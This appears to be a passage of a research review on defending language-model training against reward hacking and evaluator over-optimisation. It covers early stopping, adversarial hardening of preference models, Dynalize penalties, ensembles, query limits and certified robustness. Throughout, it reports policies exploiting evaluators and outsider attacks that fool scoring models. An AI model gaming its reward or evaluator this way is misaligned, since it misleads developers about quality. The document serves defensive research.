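The simplest defence is to stop training before quality falls, so other defences are worth using only if they do better than that. Stopping at the right time requires an independent measure of quality. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had a stronger model grade about 100 outputs at each check, and in some runs they checked every 50 steps. They found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so a developer should save earlier versions of the model. It also began at different points in different runs, so a step count that worked once is a poor guide to the next run.

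Early stopping prevents a loss of quality, but it cannot produce the improvement that a better evaluator would have. Ye and Benton trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short stories and used the same kind of model to grade them. The best checkpoint improved only 8% as much as a model trained directly on a stronger model's grades. The figure was 39% when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments.

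Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works much like early stopping. Relying on the penalty alone can reduce the quality of the final policy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a small preference model. They had to raise the penalty's weight to 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

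Developers can also filter out rewrites that drift from the original. This blocks crude exploits such as gibberish, but Roth and colleagues' rewriter passed its filters and still changed the sentiment of many texts.

### Training the evaluator on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM, their attack on preference models, to train models that resist it. They paired each of about 1,000 answers from the attacking policy with an above-average answer from the starting model, and labelled the attacking policy's answer as worse without asking annotators. They added these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new preference model from scratch, then attacked that model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

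Ordinary policies trained against the hardened model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. In the controlled test with a gold model, however, their best quality was only slightly higher. Hardening therefore mainly gives a developer more room for error in deciding when to stop. The whole process took 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were so similar that the preference model overfitted to them.

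The failure of Adv-RM's own attack is little evidence about how other attacks would fare. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether protection against one attack carries over to others. They hardened preference models, retrievers (which find candidate pages for a search query) and rerankers (which order those pages). Their attacks edited existing texts, so they are closer to rewriting than Adv-RM's attack is.

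Three of the attacks searched for small edits. Each search ran for up to 512 steps, scored 256 versions of the text per step and kept the best. Against a preference model, a search succeeded if its edits made the worse of two answers outscore the better one. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose at all. The table shows success rates against a 3-billion-parameter preference model.

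| Hardened with | Typos and moved words | Swaps found with gradients | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and moved words | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Swaps found with gradients | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
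| Several methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Natural word swaps, in which a language model suggests replacements that fit the sentence, most resemble what a rewriter does. None of the training methods stopped them, but the combined method lengthened the average search from 49 steps to 83, or from about 12,000 scored versions to 21,000. Training the scoring model to give paraphrases similar scores was among the weakest methods, even though it sounds like the natural defence against a rewriter.

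Protection against one attack sometimes made another slightly easier. Training rerankers on inserted sentences cut the success rate of such insertions from 21.1% to 0.2%, but raised the success rates of all three kinds of small edit by about two percentage points. Retrievers were the hardest to protect, and natural word swaps still worked on them every time after the combined training.

Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter policies against hardened and ordinary preference models. With one KL penalty, an LLM judge preferred answers from the policy trained against the hardened model in 46% of comparisons and answers from the other policy in 40%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty, the figures were 46% and 43%. Stronger hardening brought no significant further gain, and it made the preference model slightly worse at predicting ordinary preferences than a model with no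 hardening.

Developers and owners can both use adversarial training, but it gives owners less lasting protection. An outsider can train a new rewriter against the hardened evaluator, and the owner may not know what kind of attack to prepare for.

### Patching known flaws

A developer who has found a hack can block it directly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick their policies had exploited, the policies soon switched to another. These policies had already learned several tricks, and policies that had not might take longer to find a replacement.

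In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried a more thorough repair on a policy that writes replies for clinical counselling. They had a list of bad habits from an earlier run, such as asking several questions at once. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring reply that had none of the habits and a reply that had at least one. They then retrained the preference model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original training examples.

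The new model was as accurate as the old one on ordinary comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%), but a policy trained against it still hacked it. The policy's score kept rising while its results on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. Most of the habits the policy learned were not on the list. Repairing known flaws, especially serious ones, may still be worthwhile, but it did not make the evaluator safe to optimise against for long.

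### Updating the target during training

Because new habits kept appearing, Baldo and colleagues designed a method called Dynalize that looks for them while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs, along with their scores and the penalties already in force. It looks for undesirable habits that the preference model seems to reward, and can add one new penalty at a time. A second language model checks every output against the current list, and the reward becomes

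reward = preference model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty is removed from the list once no sampled output triggers it. The policy had 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token, and was trained for 200 steps. The table shows scores on a separate benchmark for each task. "Late" is the average score from step 150 onwards.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
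|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize beat even the best checkpoint of the ordinary run, so early stopping could not have produced the same gain. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the scores towards Dynalize, but a judge model from another company found a similar gap. Late in training, it scored Dynalize at 4.05 and the ordinary run at 3.59.

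Many of the habits were harmless in any single output. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". A preference model that scores one text at a time cannot detect that thousands of others begin the same way. A rewriter that adds the same line of praise to every listing poses the same problem, so Dynalize should work for rewriters too.

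The method can penalise a habit only after it appears, and checking every output requires extra computation. An evaluator's owner cannot use the method in this form because it requires access to a single policy's outputs during training. An owner could look for phrases that recur across many submissions, but honest sellers who use the same chatbot would share them too.

Ye and Benton updated the evaluator. In their simpler version, they trained until over-optimisation began, collected new grades and critiques from the stronger model, and used them to rewrite the evaluator's instructions. This gained about 35% of the available improvement in the story task with about 3,000 graded samples, roughly 50 times fewer than training directly on the stronger model's grades. Almost all of the gain came from the first update. With Haiku, new instructions were no better than leaving the evaluator unchanged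 and stopping training in time.

Fine-tuning the grader on the critiques at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps worked much better. The story-writing policy achieved about 80% of the available improvement with up to 20 times fewer samples than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. Haiku achieved all of it with ten times fewer.

The written critiques were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on numerical grades alone, with as much data as in their most successful story run, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. Unlike a grade, a critique includes the reasons a story is weak.

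The "expert" in these experiments was a language model, and human critiques would cost far more. The smallest fine-tuning run used 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 for each update. At ten minutes per story, a person would need 750 hours for the first set and one update. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots. Critiques from an outside expert reduce this risk, but they cannot correct errors that the expert also makes.

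### Random changes to the target

A developer can also vary the evaluator without learning more about its flaws. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained policies against a judge with a list of criteria and ignored a random 30% or 50% of them at each step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The researchers scored all answers to the same question on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable.

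In the 8-billion-parameter policy's runs, ignoring half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The method required no additional calls to the judge. It slowed the decline but did not stop it, and in the science run the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. The best medical checkpoint scored 31.5% with the method and 31.2% without it, so a developer who could stop at the right moment would have gained little in that run. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

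Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If "well organised" and "clearly structured" each have a 50% chance of being dropped independently, at least one remains 75% of the time, so a tidy layout still earns points. Dropping similar criteria together reduces this to 50% and further improved the results.

An owner could similarly switch at random between several evaluators. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that randomly dropping criteria leaves the average direction of training unchanged and only adds noise, most of all for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. This suggests that switching evaluators would mainly delay an outsider, who with enough queries could average out the noise and learn what the evaluators reward overall.

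### Combining several evaluators

A developer or an owner can also use several evaluators at once, rather than switching between them, so that a text has to satisfy them all. Coste and colleagues trained five preference models from the same base model with different random seeds. They compared the plain average of the five scores with two more cautious rules, one that used the lowest score and one that subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed. With either cautious rule, a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation without noticeably reducing quality. A single model had needed a KL penalty twenty times as large. The plain average was less reliable, as best-of-n sampling still over-optimised against it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

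In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used mostly human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds and built preference models on each. Ensembles whose members came from different base models worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Both kinds worked better than a single model, but neither eliminated reward hacking. The members had learned from the same examples and made some of the same mistakes. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for overall quality, and a chatbot overused formulaic answers.

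A short calculation shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of J evaluators has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

Averaging four uncorrelated evaluators reduces the variance to 0.25 of a single evaluator's. If their correlation is 0.55, the variance falls only to 0.66, about the same as with 1.5 independent evaluators. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be equivalent to only 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent ones.

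In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) found that an ensemble of four real preference models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab had to estimate the ensemble's errors by comparison with another model. They prove that random noise in that model's scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble.

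Disagreement between evaluators cannot reveal an error they all share either. If four evaluators all overrate a phrase by one point, their scores are the same as for a phrase that is one point better. Adding evaluators does not remove the shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy optimised against a growing ensemble approaches the best achievable quality if the evaluators' errors average to zero. If the evaluators share a bias, the policy instead approaches the optimum for the biased score.

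The more recent *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four evaluator models from different developers, which should have had fewer errors in common. One of the four was the 4-billion-parameter policy itself. The policy was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with the average of the four verdicts as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first and then declined while the average score kept rising. A more cautious rule than the plain average might have done better.

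Evidence for cautious rules is mixed, however. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five preference models to choose the best of 32 mathematics answers. None chose correct answers significantly more often than the plain average. The test was not very sensitive, because only 3% of the answers were correct, and it involved selection rather than training. Penalising disagreement also has a drawback, because Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement is almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary answers.

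### Limits that an owner can set

An evaluator's owner can restrict how much outsiders learn about it. The evidence is strongest for query limits, although it is indirect. Tamber and colleagues caution that evaluators look more robust than they are when the attacker has a small search budget, which implies that a small budget hinders the attacker. Their search for natural word swaps needed about 12,000 scores per text on average against the ordinary preference model, so a limit of 100 per text should defeat many of these searches. Kaneko's attack on AI peer reviewers also gained less when other researchers repeated it with fewer attempts.

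Limiting the number of queries per text is less effective against a trained rewriter, because a seller with many listings can pool the evaluator's replies across them. The evaluator's owner would have to limit each seller's total queries, and the seller could get around that by opening more accounts.

Coarser scores reveal less per query, which in theory limits an outsider's gain. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies still learned to exploit judges that gave only yes-or-no verdicts within 300 steps. The experiments didn't include a comparison with finer scores, so we can't tell whether the coarse verdicts slowed the policies down. Coarser scores also give honest sellers less guidance.

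Keeping the evaluator secret forces an outsider to train against a substitute. This should keep them from exploiting flaws specific to the secret evaluator, but not weaknesses that many evaluators share. StealthRL, for example, evaded even detectors it had never trained against.

### Guarantees against word changes

The defences above can only be tested against known attacks. Certified robustness methods instead prove that no edit of a specified kind can change the label a classifier gives a particular text.

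One way to obtain such a proof is to run the classifier on random samples of the text's words and take a majority vote. Suppose each word has a 10% chance of being included in a sample. If someone replaces three words, 73% of samples (0.9³) contain none of them, so at most 27% of the votes can change. If the classifier labelled more than 77% of samples of the original review "negative", the majority stays negative whichever three words are replaced and whatever replaces them.

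The guarantee weakens rapidly as more words change. With 20 replacements, 88% of samples contain at least one new word, so even a unanimous vote could be overturned. Other methods allow every word to change, but only to a synonym from a fixed list, so they can calculate the worst possible combination. Neither approach covers free paraphrase, which can change most of the words, merge two sentences or move the conclusion to the beginning, in more ways than a fixed list can include. A certificate also does not show that the original verdict was right, since a listing that already contains an invented guarantee can have a stable score.

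Afrin and Shihab developed a different kind of guarantee, which bounds how far an ensemble can overrate the answer it selects from a given number of candidates. The guarantee does not restrict how answers are worded, so it could in principle cover paraphrases. When they applied it to mathematics answers with 80 pairs of test examples, the bound was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.
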